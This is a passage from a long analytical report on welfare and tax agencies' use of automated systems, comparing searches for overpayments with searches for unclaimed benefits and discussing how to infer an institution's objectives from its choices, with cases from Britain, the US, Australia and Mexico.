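The first row shows the report's headline result, a 71 per cent fall, but the 1.8 per cent is only six of 335 people. The second row shows the trial's main measure, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups already differed on the last two measures before the programme began. People who answer a stranger's call and accept help may also be in less trouble than people who can't be reached, in ways that county records don't show.

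The director of the California Policy Lab told LAist that 90 per cent of people complete the programme and are still housed. The programme's effect is smaller than this figure suggests, because about three-quarters of the people on the list would not have become homeless even without it.

### Does software drift towards control?

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) classifies a system as supportive when the state bears the burden of its false positives and as controlling when the recipient does, with Michigan and Los Angeles as the two extremes. The paper's main claim is that systems drift easily from support to control under ordinary budget pressure, but return only when a court, a legislature or a scandal forces the change. Dedyaev calls this an "institutional ratchet".

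The proposed cause is that savings are easier to count than harm prevented. An official can put recovered overpayments into next year's budget request, but will find it harder to claim credit for preventing an eviction. Targeted Case Review, which DWP judges mainly by savings, fits this explanation quite well.

Dedyaev tested the claim on six American systems. Besides Michigan's and Los Angeles County's, they were New York's unemployment fraud detection, a Washington State programme for young people leaving foster care, an Illinois system that assigns Medicaid patients to health plans, and a Pennsylvania county's screening tool for child welfare. Dedyaev rated six features of each at two or more moments in its history. This gave 14 time points and 84 ratings, based on 52 documents. (The paper's own list of cases contains only 13 time points.)

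New York's labour department introduced fraud detection during the emergency of 2020 and then made it permanent. The department has publicly claimed that it prevented more than $36 billion of fraud. When the State Comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, it couldn't document the figure and refused to give them the data they needed to check it. The auditors couldn't compel any change, and a bill on the subject passed one house of the legislature but never got a vote in the other.

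Dedyaev treats the $36 billion as evidence of what the department chooses to advertise rather than how much fraud it stopped. That is sensible, but it weakens the proposed cause, that savings are easier to count than prevented harm. Prevented fraud is as hypothetical as prevented homelessness, because both depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If anything, Los Angeles is the one counting properly, because it uses a control group. The New York case shows that an agency can announce a large savings figure and keep using it after auditors have failed to verify it.

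Washington complicates the claim about direction. The designers there recorded in advance which kind of error they were willing to accept, and the legislature strengthened the system's supportive side with two laws, in 2018 and 2022, the second of which added funding. Both went through the ordinary legislative process, without a scandal or years of litigation. Dedyaev answers that the ratchet still holds because these laws reinforced support, which can be easy, and didn't reverse control, which is hard. But the paper also counts legislation as outside force. If that includes an ordinary law with a budget attached, it is hard to see what a routine return to support by an elected government would look like.

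The evidence that reversal is expensive comes from Michigan, the only one of the six cases where anyone reversed a controlling system. Dedyaev compares a single administrative decision in 2013 with nine years of litigation and $20 million. But the agency had begun developing the software with contractors in 2011, and it switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, four months after the first lawsuit. Building the system therefore took about two years, and stopping its worst feature took less than two. Most of the nine years of litigation concerned compensation, which matters a great deal to the people owed it but isn't part of the cost of changing the software.

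It is also doubtful that MiDAS drifted. Fraud detection was one of its main functions from the day it went live, and Dedyaev's first two time points for Michigan both begin in 2013. The system's declared and specified objectives seem to have differed from the start, though the paper codes this difference as movement from support to control.

The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because Dedyaev picked each system to illustrate a particular part of the ratchet. Only three of the six, in Michigan, New York and Illinois, moved towards control, while the Pennsylvania tool did not change position during nine years of outside criticism. Dedyaev therefore narrows the claim to systems that can impose penalties, have little human oversight before the decision and become more firmly fixed in law over time. This narrower claim is more plausible, but it supports few conclusions about welfare software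 in general.

One person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second reader of the same documents would have given the same ratings. Dedyaev published the codebook, so someone could check. Dedyaev also writes that both unemployment systems emerged from the pandemic, but MiDAS was more than six years old by then, which undermines the paper's attempt to rule out crisis as an explanation. Dedyaev acknowledges that the written record is fuller where there was a conflict and that Los Angeles's trial results are still missing. An agency that quietly softened a harsh system might leave hardly any documents for a study like this to find.

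Federal tax audits are a partial counterexample from outside the paper's sample. After outside researchers exposed the racial gap, the IRS cut its main programme of EITC audits by more than half in a year, though no court order or new law required it to.

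## Reasons for the imbalance other than a hidden aim

Governments could have ordinary reasons for using automation mostly to find what citizens owe. A critic who infers a hidden aim has to rule these out, and six are worth testing properly because they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Law | Agencies search in every direction the law allows |
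| Budgets | Governments fund searches that lower their own spending, and people look for unclaimed benefits where somebody else pays for them |
| Data | Agencies look for underpaid claimants as readily as overpaid ones, but seldom for people who never claimed |
| Capacity | Software handles simple cases in every direction, and complex ones wait for staff |
| Fraud | Detection concentrates on organised fraud and on the moment before payment |
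| Suppliers | Agencies buy whatever companies can show a return on |

### Legal powers to use data

Officials generally can't pay a benefit until somebody claims it, which is why an agency doesn't start paying people like C, who qualify but never applied. The rule doesn't stop the agency from writing to them, so the limits on which records officials may search matter more.

Britain's new power to get data from banks is part of a law about overpayments, the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*. Its chapters deal with investigation, recovery and penalties, and none deals with money that claimants are missing out on. DWP can now take debts straight from bank accounts. It can also, in some circumstances, ask a court to ban people from driving if they owe at least £1,000, according to Sullivan's *Benefits and banks*, an article for welfare rights advisers.

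The bank-data power itself is less one-sided, because its legal purpose is to help identify "incorrect payments", which include payments that are too low. But it covers only people whose accounts already receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, so it can't be used to find anyone who never claimed. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) lists the prevalence of overpayments, but not of underpayments, among the things officials may consider before sending a bank a request, though the list is open-ended. If staff happen to find an underpayment, DWP promises to correct it.

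Ministers proposed these limits, and MPs debated them in March 2025. Hansard's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) records five amendments in that part of the debate. The Conservatives wanted to add Housing Benefit and accounts that other people hold on a claimant's behalf. The Liberal Democrats and the Greens wanted to remove Pension Credit or stop ministers from adding more benefits. None of the five would have let DWP look for people who were missing out on benefits.

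Siân Berry, a Green MP, argued that unclaimed and underclaimed benefits were "the bigger issue", according to Hansard's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2025). But she wanted to delete the bill's bank-checking power rather than use it to find people missing out on benefits. The anti-poverty charities and disability groups in the campaign described in Big Brother Watch's *What do the Government's bank spying powers mean for me?* (2025) also wanted it deleted, as did more than 240,000 people who signed a petition. Their position makes sense, because to find non-claimants through bank records, DWP would have to search the accounts of people who receive no benefits, a much bigger intrusion than the one they opposed.

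Australia's general rules are less restrictive. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, publishes voluntary guidelines on data matching (OAIC (2014)). They cover large matches that agencies use to select people for "administrative action", which means anything that materially affects a person. The guidelines give three examples, all harmful to the person: cutting a benefit, opening an investigation and disclosing something embarrassing. But the list isn't exhaustive, and the definition is wide enough to include offering someone money. Under the guidelines, agencies should also count non-financial benefits when they decide whether a match is worthwhile. A separate 1990 law, with binding guidelines, governs matches between tax and benefit records that use tax file numbers.

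The Dutch record is more lopsided. SyRI had its own legislation years before the bill on finding people with unclaimed benefits reached a vote.

The law could therefore explain much of the failure to find people who never claimed, at least where only bank or tax records would reveal them. But it explains very little of the failure to correct existing awards when DWP already has the facts, as it does for the parents who miss out on the disabled child element.

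### How budgets count corrections

A forecast of benefit spending starts from what the government will pay if nothing changes. That figure already includes overpayments and leaves out unclaimed benefits. Stopping an overpayment therefore lowers the forecast, and finding someone who hasn't claimed raises it, even if both bring payments closer to what people are entitled to.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, validated savings of up to £940 million over five years from the bank-data power. DWP expects to save about £500 million a year once the system is fully running, by finding 50,000 to 100,000 overpayments annually.

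On the other side, DWP projected that wider use of its Pension Credit letters would lead to 32,000 to 41,000 more awards. In the trial, the extra awards averaged about £2,400 a year.

```
effect on forecast benefit spending, per year
   bank-data checks, fully running     about -£500m
   Pension Credit letters              about +£77m to +£99m
```

The figure for the letters is a rough calculation, not an official costing. Both signs are correct. A government that pays the extra awards has less money for other things. The Dutch minister who needed one-off money to include general assistance had the same problem.

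The budget explanation also correctly predicts who looks for unclaimed benefits. When a council helps a pensioner claim Pension Credit, the council pays for the staff and software but DWP pays for the benefit. Most of the Welsh councils in the pilot started with Pension Credit.

American states are under more direct pressure. The New York Sun's *Trump Takes Dramatic Step Toward Curbing Rampant Fraud in State Unemployment Programs* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the Department of Labor has threatened to withhold administrative funding from states with high error rates. The federal government provides about $4 billion of this funding a year, and the states paid out $39 billion in unemployment benefits in 2025. The article measures error by overpayments, which averaged 12.7 per cent across the states and reached 22.3 per cent in New York. State officials who might lose the money that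 pays for staff have an obvious reason to look for overpayments first.

Tax enforcement fits badly with the explanation that governments simply fund whatever brings in money. Congress took back most of the IRS's extra enforcement funding, even though audits of complex partnerships return an estimated $20 for each dollar spent. Program Integrity Alliance's *Insights* lists an article on a similar case, in which House Republicans wanted to cut the Government Accountability Office, whose work is valued in the article at $123 for every dollar it costs.

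Even so, budgets probably explain more of the imbalance in welfare than any other reason. The UN press release named cutting spending as one of the "real motives" behind digital welfare, so a government that blames its budget accepts part of the critics' conclusion. But it can fairly deny that the motive was hidden. The savings are in a public factsheet, and when the chair of the Public Accounts Committee opened the House of Commons hearing on overpayments, the first reason given for DWP's case reviews and data analytics was "to generate savings".

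### What the records can prove

Agencies know a lot about claimants and little about everyone else, which explains why they look for A and B more often than C. It doesn't explain why they look for A and not B, but differences in the records might, since some records are better evidence of one kind of mistake than the other.

A balance at one bank shows only the minimum that someone has, so it can suggest an overpayment far more strongly than an underpayment. For example, if a Universal Credit claimant has declared savings of £10,000 and their bank reports £17,000, they are probably over the £16,000 limit, whatever they hold elsewhere. If the bank reports £7,000, the claimant may have moved £3,000 to another bank, or their savings may have fallen, in which case DWP is deducting £69.60 a month when it should deduct £17.40.

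Even the £17,000 needs checking. Sullivan points out that claimants may hold money in trust for somebody else, and that this month's wages don't count as savings yet.

DWP could still use bank data to look for underpayments. Its code allows requests about balances between £6,000 and £16,000. Staff could compare these balances with what claimants declared and ask about any difference. Claimants whose savings had fallen below £6,000 are harder to find. The Act forbids DWP to share personal data, so it can't tell the bank what each person declared and would have to ask about every benefit account with a low balance. That would be hard to justify as proportionate. The government doesn't intend to publish its search criteria, so outsiders won't know whether DWP tries either search.

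Robodebt is a serious counterexample to the data explanation. Australia used annual tax records to look for debts, even though those records were better evidence of underpayments than of overpayments.

Missing data is a much better explanation of the imbalance for worsening disabilities, which DWP's files don't show, and for unpaid wages, where the payroll file leaves out the hours.

### When staff can't keep up

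Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, is an example of a real shortage of capacity. HMRC's systems alert DWP when a carer's earnings or pension may affect the benefit. Under the previous government, DWP had enough staff to investigate only half of these alerts. For the other half, it had the data but nobody to act on it, although Andrew Western, the minister, told MPs that a lack of data was a principal cause of carers' overpayments.

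The shortage limited a search for citizens' debts, and this left carers worse off, because an overpayment keeps growing until someone stops it. The government then funded investigation of all the alerts from April 2025, which doubled capacity without new technology.

Limited capacity explains a good deal of the imbalance in tax, where mail audits are cheap and partnership audits need experienced examiners. It also helps explain why labour inspectors recover so little. It explains less in welfare, because a case reviewer can raise an award about as easily as lower it, and DWP found thousands of reviewers when it wanted them.

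### The case for fraud detection

Some of the people who defraud benefit systems are professional criminals, and they can take large sums, as they did from the American pandemic programmes. In 2020 California wasn't regularly checking unemployment claims against its prison records. District attorneys identified about 20,000 prisoners who had received over $140 million in less than six months, and an audit later put the cost at $810 million. *More Information Sharing Means Fewer Taxpayer Losses to Fraud* (2025), a post by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reports these figures. It also cites the Government Accountability Office's estimate that unemployment benefit fraud during the pandemic probably came to between $100 billion and $135 billion.

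Talcove (2026), in *Protecting the Safety Net*, told a Senate subcommittee that criminal networks use stolen or partly invented identities and can submit thousands of applications in minutes, often from abroad. They now use AI to produce convincing payslips and invoices, so asking for documents no longer stops them. A Social Security watchdog official similarly says in Graham (2026), *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, that the government and criminals are both turning to AI.

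Very little of this money is recovered. Miller (2026), in *Statement on the Creation of the National Fraud Detection Center*, puts fraud across all the pandemic programmes at more than $300 billion and recoveries at about $1.4 billion, less than half of one per cent. An agency that wants to stop organised fraud therefore has to check before it pays. Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that does this, prevented, detected or recovered $652 million in the 2023 financial year and $11.7 billion in 2025, after more programmes adopted it, though fewer than one in ten use it fully.

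Fraud also harms honest claimants. Talcove argues that when an agency can't tell which applications are risky, it demands more paperwork from everyone, and people in a crisis wait longer for help. A system that could identify the few risky applications would let the rest through quickly. Fraud may also reduce public support for benefits. A British minister told MPs that it takes money from public services and erodes trust (Westminster Brief's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*). If voters come to believe that a benefit mostly enriches criminals, they may let a government cut it, and everyone who depends on it would lose far more than they could have gained from better take-up campaigns. On this view, an agency that puts fraud first is protecting claimants, contrary to what its critics say.

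The US government acted on this case on 24 August 2026, when the Department of Justice (2026) opened the National Fraud Detection Center, a prosecutor-led team that combines data from federal programmes to generate criminal leads. Its members include the FBI, the Treasury, the IRS's criminal investigators and about a dozen inspectors general, and officials from seven states also take part. PYMNTS's *DOJ Deploys 500 Prosecutors to Stop Fraud Against Government Programs* (2026) reported that the department's new fraud division would have about 500 lawyers by the same date.

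In June the House of Representatives passed bills that would bring together hundreds of government data sources around the payment system. EPIC's *Fraud-focused bills passed by House follow 'DOGE playbook,' privacy experts warn* (2026) quotes a lawyer who objected that Congress had rejected national data banks of this kind in other contexts. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, wants the new data links to cover emergency programmes too, because one pandemic unemployment scheme had an improper payment rate of 36 per cent.

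Miller welcomes the new centre but thinks it does the wrong job, because prosecutors get their leads after the money has gone. The proposed alternative is one shared way for agencies to confirm whom they are paying, along with a legal power to pause a suspicious payment briefly. The process would have to be fast enough that legitimate claimants don't have to wait, and Michigan's system lacked such a process.

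This is a strong case for checking identities before payment and for pursuing gangs. The claim about public support is plausible, but neither Talcove nor the minister gives data on it. The Do Not Pay figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many legitimate payments the system stopped.

The case does less to explain the searches that critics complain about most. Robodebt looked for people whose income varied, and its method would have been useless against a gang with stolen identities. Britain's bank checks look for ordinary claimants with too much in savings. The Conservatives warned that organised fraudsters could hide behind accounts that other people hold for claimants, yet DWP's code bars staff from using data about those people unless they claim a benefit themselves. That restriction may be right on privacy grounds, but a government concerned mainly with organised fraud is unlikely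 to have started with these checks.

A good deal of American anti-fraud work isn't aimed at claimants. One of the Program Integrity Alliance's articles is about a White House task force's sweep of hospices, and that sweep also had a problem with false positives. Hospices are care providers, so the task force was looking for debts owed by businesses.

AEI's largest figure is the roughly $590 billion in improper payments that agencies attributed, over four years, to not using information available to them. AEI presents this as a loss to taxpayers, but the federal definition of an improper payment includes underpayments. An agency that never looks at a wage record will pay some people too much and others too little. The figure is a good argument for comparing records, but not for acting only on the mismatches that favour the state.

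### What suppliers sell

Talcove is chief executive of LexisNexis Special Services, which would benefit from the front-end identity checks the testimony recommends. Defense One's *The Next Five Years of Fraud* describes a roundtable of officials from federal agencies and both houses of Congress, and concludes that agencies must act earlier to prevent fraud. The sponsor was Socure, which sells identity verification. Thomson Reuters promotes AI for the same market with stories of large frauds, such as one in which four people billed about $20 million to federally funded programmes and other insurers.

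Lawmakers therefore hear often and in detail about one kind of error, though the suppliers may be right about fraud. People who don't know that they are missing a benefit have no comparable lobby. Public money for the technology also often comes with a set purpose. The House version of the 2025 budget bill included $25 million for AI to reduce improper payments, according to Third Way's *How AI Could Play a Role in Making Government Work*.

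But suppliers can also measure the return on finding unclaimed benefits, as Policy in Practice does in its publicity, and councils pay for its software. A finance ministry can pay for a fraud system out of the money the system saves, while the gains from a take-up system go to residents, so the buyer has to find the fee elsewhere. The supplier explanation therefore depends largely on the budget one. It can explain which products agencies hear about, and perhaps how fast they buy, but DWP's biggest search for overpayments uses simple rules and thousands of staff, and didn't need a software company to promote it.

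### Constraints that governments chose

A critic can reply that the government created many of these obstacles itself. If ministers write a law for finding overpayments, they can't then use that law as an excuse for not finding anything else, because leaving out the power to do so was also a choice that needs explaining.

This reply holds well for Carer's Allowance, where a single funding decision removed the shortage of staff. It also holds for DWP's savings targets, since ministers could set a matching target for money restored to claimants at any time. In the American unemployment system, it applies more to the federal government than to the state agencies. A state agency doesn't choose the Department of Labor's threat to its funding, so its search for overpayments shows little about its own aims.

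The imbalance is not evidence of a hidden aim where it results from limits nobody chose. A balance at one bank is a poor guide to someone's total savings, and a payroll file doesn't show that an illness has worsened. The same is true of limits that exist to protect citizens, such as the ban on banks giving DWP details of what claimants buy. Claimants' own defenders wanted stricter limits of this kind, which counts against treating them as evidence of bad faith.

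Other constraints fall in between. When the British government dropped its plan to collect exact working hours, it put employers' costs ahead of better data on underpaid workers, but it gave the reason in public. The broad bands of hours still collected date from an older benefit. Different people made decisions like these over decades, so it is a mistake to treat their combined effect as an institution's aim.

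A critic who turns from DWP to the ministers who wrote the 2025 Act has to rule out the same ordinary reasons again, because those ministers had a forecast, a worried public and real fraud to deal with.

The parents who miss the disabled child element are the hardest case to explain without a hidden aim. DWP has both records, the law allows it to act, the comparison is simple, and there is no fraud to catch. DWP's computer systems may make the job harder than it looks, but one council found such families in its own records. The remaining explanations are the cost of paying them, or the possibility that nobody at DWP has made it their job to look.

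## Inferring an institution's objective from its choices

If DWP doesn't look for parents who are missing out on the disabled child element, the reason could be that paying them would cost too much or that nobody there has the job of looking. We could learn something about how much DWP values paying them from the first reason, but almost nothing from the second. The parents go without the same money either way, so an outsider who sees only the result can't tell which reason is right.

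Economists use a method called *revealed preference* to infer values from choices. It identifies which values would justify taking one option when another was available. The chooser doesn't have to explain the choice, so the method is useful for studying institutions that explain little. But the analyst has to know what the options were and what the chooser expected from each.

### What one choice can show

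Suppose an agency can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. Project A would recover £5 million of overpayments, and project B would get £15 million of unclaimed benefits to people entitled to them. The agency picks A.

Suppose the agency values a recovered pound at 1 and a pound that reaches an entitled person at v. For now, we treat the benefit payment itself as neutral, since the law intends these people to have the money.

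```
A is worth    5 x 1
B is worth   15 x v
choosing A implies   15v < 5,   so   v < 1/3
```

If the agency knew all this, it values a pound for an entitled person less than a third as much as a pound recovered. If its declared objective is correct payment, it should value the two equally, so its choice fits that objective poorly.

The result depends on the full £15 million reaching entitled people. If only 15 per cent of it did, which is the share of contacted households that ended up with an award in the Welsh pilot, B would deliver £2.25 million, and choosing A would imply only that v is below about 2.2. The agency could value a pound paid to entitled people twice as much as a pound recovered and still sensibly choose A, so we could infer almost nothing about its objective from the choice.

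A finance ministry would also object to treating the payments as neutral, because A brings in public money and B spends it. Let c be the cost the agency attaches to each pound of benefit it pays, and let p be the share of B's money that arrives.

```
choosing A implies   15p(v - c) < 5,   so   v < c + 1/(3p)
```

| | All of B's money arrives | 15 per cent arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Payments are neutral (c = 0) | v < 0.33 | v < 2.22 |
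| Payments are a full cost (c = 1) | v < 1.33 | v < 3.22 |

The agency made the same choice in all four cells. A critic who argues for the top left cell has to show that B would have worked and that payments shouldn't count as a cost. The agency can reply that it does count them, but it would then be admitting that it treats lawful payments as losses, which is hard to reconcile with a declared aim of paying people what they are due.

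The calculation also ignores how A affects the people who have to repay. Suppose a pound is worth v in any claimant's hands, entitled or not, and 1 in the government's. Then A is worth 5(1 - v) and B is worth 15p(v - 1). Choosing A now implies that v is below 1, however little of B's money would arrive. This bound is firmer, but only because the calculation now ignores the legal difference between an overpayment and an entitlement.

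Real agencies usually do some of both, as DWP does with its case reviews and Pension Credit letters. The bound then applies to the last pound spent on each. Published averages can mislead here, because a review programme may save a lot on average while its newest reviewers find very little.

### The values implied by a Mexican programme

Economists have applied this reasoning to governments for decades. McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, set out a method for inferring a rule that an organisation behaves "as if" it were following. The second part, McFadden (1976), applied the method to the California highways division's choice of freeway routes and tested how the division weighed indirect costs and benefits.

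Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to infer a programme's objective from how it ranks people. Their example is PROGRESA, which began in 1997 and paid poor Mexican families cash if they went to regular doctor's visits or sent their children to school. Officials ranked households with a poverty score. A household might rank highly because it would gain a lot from the money or because the policy favours households like it, and the ranking alone doesn't show which.

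The method separates the two in two steps:

1. Estimate how much each kind of household gains. Officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. By comparing them, the researchers could estimate the effect on consumption, young children's sick days and missed school days.
2. Find the values that make the actual ranking most likely, given those gains and some random error.

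```
value of paying a household =
    weight on that household
    x (value of its gains in consumption, health and schooling
       + a fixed value for being paid at all)
```

If the score ranks two households equally and one of them gains twice as much, the score implicitly gives that household half the weight.

The table shows some of the results, on a logarithmic scale. A positive number favours the group, or larger values of the characteristic.

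| | Priority in the original ranking | Implied weight, original score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Weight residents preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.61 | -0.17 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Income | -0.24 | -0.19 | -0.07 | -0.07 |
| Household size | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | -1.01 | -0.73 | -0.42 | -0.07 |

*(The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents. Its figure for income is very uncertain.)*

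PROGRESA tended to rank indigenous households higher, but they also gained much more from the money. Once that larger gain is taken into account, their implied weight was about a sixth lower than other households'. This result depends on the method. Their implied weight becomes higher than other households' if the analysis values consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or uses only who was eligible instead of the full ranking. The safer conclusion is that the ranking greatly overstates any favouritism.

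The apparent mismatch with residents' views is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), reported a smaller survey in which residents leaned slightly against indigenous households, but the estimate was too imprecise to mean much.

Another result looks like a clear case of objective misalignment. Policy documents emphasised poverty and the health and education of poor children, but effects on health and schooling made up less than 1 per cent of the programme's implied value. About 45 per cent came from consumption, and the rest from simply paying people.

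Mexico's officials built the score to approximate which households were poor, and pursued children's health and schooling mainly through the conditions attached to the money. Björkegren and colleagues leave those conditions out of their analysis for simplicity, so we can't conclude from it that the government didn't care about children's health. A critic who studies only the software that selects people can likewise misjudge an institution's aims, because the institution may pursue some of them by other means.

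The method also relies on several assumptions:

- Some characteristics must affect how much a household gains without affecting how much the policy values it. For PROGRESA, the researchers chose fine details of a household's mix of ages and sexes. Without such an assumption, an analyst could explain any ranking entirely by favouritism.
- The policy places no value on outcomes that the analyst leaves out.
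- Every household costs about the same to treat. This was nearly true of the PROGRESA families studied.
- If the values are to describe the policymakers and not just the policy, the policymakers must have had roughly correct beliefs about who would gain. PROGRESA's designers wrote the first score before the experiment had measured anything.

*The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) calls the result a "value audit" and suggests that civil society groups could run one without the government's permission. To audit the choice between A and B, the groups would need good estimates of how each search affects the people it finds. For unclaimed benefits, DWP's trial of Pension Credit letters is a starting point for those estimates. DWP's savings figures for its case reviews don't show what happened to the claimants.

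### When a choice reveals little

An agency's choice reveals nothing about its view of an alternative its officials had never heard of. DWP can't easily claim such ignorance about Pension Credit, because in 2010 it ran an experiment that paid pensioners without a claim. But officials could know that a search for entitled pensioners was possible without knowing what it would find, and DWP's first list of pensioners likely to be entitled was wrong about seven times in ten. Officials who expected a search to fail may still have cared a good deal about entitled people.

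What an institution does after somebody tells it is therefore better evidence than its original choice. The IRS cut its audits of tax-credit claimants by more than half soon after it acknowledged the racial gap, which is some reason to think it had never wanted the gap. An agency that read a convincing trial of B and went on funding only A would have a harder time pleading ignorance. (It could still avoid commissioning the trial. That is a choice too, but a cheap study left undone is weak evidence of anything except a lack of curiosity.)

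Habit causes a similar problem. An agency may run A's query this year because it did last year, without comparing it with alternatives. Some risk scores in the IRS's Dependent Database hadn't changed since 2001, and it seems unlikely that anyone reaffirmed them every year.

Part of what looks like habit is the time it takes to switch. The Welsh councils needed almost five months on average to set up their search. If B lost five months of its first year, it would deliver £8.75 million, and choosing A would imply only that v is below 0.57. In the second year the bound would return to a third. Setup time is therefore a weaker excuse for choosing A in later years, provided that somebody reconsiders the budget each year.

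Even a well-informed, deliberate choice usually fits several objectives. An agency might choose A because it cares little about people entitled to payments, or because it counts payments as losses. It might also doubt that B would work, or fear headlines about fraud. In *Identification of Preferences and Evaluation of Income Tax Policy*, Manski (2012) criticizes research on tax and work for imposing strong assumptions about people's preferences that "lack foundation". An analyst who assumes c = 0 without defending it makes much the same mistake.

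Looking at more of an institution's choices can narrow down its possible objectives if those objectives would lead to different choices. An agency that only wants to save money should drop a search for overpayments that costs more than it recovers. If it keeps the search, either it must also want something else, such as deterrence or a reputation for toughness, or it hasn't checked whether the search covers its costs. DWP couldn't say whether its fraud model for advances had done so, so we can't yet apply this test to that model.

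### Can an institution have an aim?

A deeper objection is that an institution, unlike a person, has no preferences to reveal. Suppose three directors vote between A and B, and their values for v are 0.2, 0.3 and 5, so A wins two to one. The bound of a third is correct for the two who voted for A, but the average of the three is about 1.8. Concluding that the agency barely cares about entitled people would misrepresent the third director's view.

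Legal scholars have long argued about whether a legislature can have an intention, because judges often ask what a legislature intended. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that several rival schools of interpretation all assume that a complex body with many members has no subjective intention on hard questions. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that Congress has no collective intention but gives a different reason, that it lacks the structure of delegation found in, for example, a corporation.

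If Doerfler is right, the objection is weaker for a benefits agency than for a parliament. An agency has a chain of command, so a senior official can adopt a savings target on its behalf and tell thousands of staff to meet it. The objection is strong again when a critic treats "the government" as one chooser, combining the MPs who passed a law, the ministry that set the budget and the agency that bought the software.

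*Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, a book on how lawyers read statutes, offers another reply. Groups like Congress do act and make decisions, and looking for their intent means interpreting those decisions in context, without imagining a collective mind. McFadden's "as if" and the idea of an operative objective similarly don't require a collective mind.

It seems right to describe institutions as behaving as if they had objectives, but such descriptions have limits. If DWP behaves as if recovered money matters more than money restored to claimants, that pattern may help predict its next budget. It doesn't show that anyone at DWP holds that view, so it can't support an accusation of bad faith. Such an accusation needs evidence about particular people, such as the contractor's advice in Michigan to automate because staff were reluctant to find fraud.

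### How an aim changes on its way into a model

An aim can also change without anyone wanting it to. *Problem formulation* is data scientists' term for turning a goal into something a model can predict. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how an aim changed this way at an American company where one of them worked on the data science team for six months.

One of its businesses, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A manager there wanted to improve these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The goal then went through several versions:

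```
keep the dealers as customers
  -> send them better leads
  -> send each dealer the people that dealer would lend to
  -> send people with a credit score above 500
```

The team gave up on predicting each dealer's decisions because few dealers shared them. It had credit scores for about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Business analysts suggested 500 as the cut-off because people above it were much more likely to get a loan.

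Someone with a score of 450 would have fared very differently under the last two versions. If the model matched people with dealers, that person might still reach a dealer willing to lend. Under the cut-off, no dealer would ever see the application. An analyst who applied revealed preference to the cut-off might infer that CarCorp placed no value on serving people below 500, when it had really just run out of data. (The model was barely better than a coin toss for people near the cut-off, and the company halted the project.)

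Passi and Barocas found that data, cost and business needs shaped the problem far more than the staff's moral views did, and that the staff didn't explicitly debate the ethics of what they were building. They report a similar pattern in the company's other projects. They studied a private company and don't show that public bodies work the same way, although DWP and HMRC also have to build with the records they have.

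*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it actually predicted how much each patient would cost, because insurance claims record costs well and sick people usually cost more.

Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it passed one common test for bias. But among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

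The researchers then trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The IRS's choice to rank claimants by overclaimed credits had a similar effect on whom it audited.

Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a follow-up on the health software, distinguishes an algorithm's "ideal target" from its "actual target", much like a declared and a specified objective. The makers, buyers and regulators hadn't noticed the gap between the two, so it is poor evidence that any of them wanted Black patients to get less care. Obermeyer and colleagues also call predicting cost a reasonable choice, since the care programmes were partly meant to save money.

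In the hypothetical country with the four-person file, the aim might change at each of these stages:

| Stage | The aim by then | What it means for B, whom the state underpays by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Pay people what the rules allow | B should get 400, not 300 |
| Ministry | Save a set amount by correcting payments | Raising B's award saves nothing |
| Supplier's contract | Find the cases with the most money to recover | The supplier earns nothing for finding B |
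| Model | Predict how much past reviews recovered | B scores zero, like someone paid correctly |

Each step looks sensible to the person taking it. The biggest change here happens at the ministry. If analysts retrained the model to find every kind of error, the supplier would still have no reason to look for B, and the ministry would count B as a failure to save. At CarCorp the decisive change came later, when the data ran out. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises teams to state the ideal target before they work with any data. This would at least leave a record of what changed afterwards.

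### Whose objectives?

A system can serve someone's objectives by producing what they want, whether or not anyone built it for that reason. An outsider can often check from the results whether it does this, but needs evidence about how people made the decision to know whether that was why they built it.

Project A brings in £5 million this year and project B costs £15 million, so a treasury that cares only about this year's balance prefers A by £20 million. A therefore serves the treasury's objective even if the agency chose it out of habit.

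Claimants don't all share the same objective. People who have never claimed would gain from B, and people who were overpaid lose money under A. But an overpaid carer whose debt is growing every week may be glad if the agency finds the mistake early.

Ministers want savings they can announce, but they also want to avoid another Robodebt. Those aims conflict when the quickest way to save is to send out payment demands nobody has checked. A supplier earns its fee from whichever project the agency buys, so it will prefer one project over another only if that one is easier to sell.

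Employers gain nothing directly from either project, but they have a strong interest in which records exist. The British government's decision not to collect exact working hours helped employers who underpay and hurt their competitors who pay properly. There is no sign, however, that officials meant to protect lawbreakers.

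## How a public auditor could test for a mismatch

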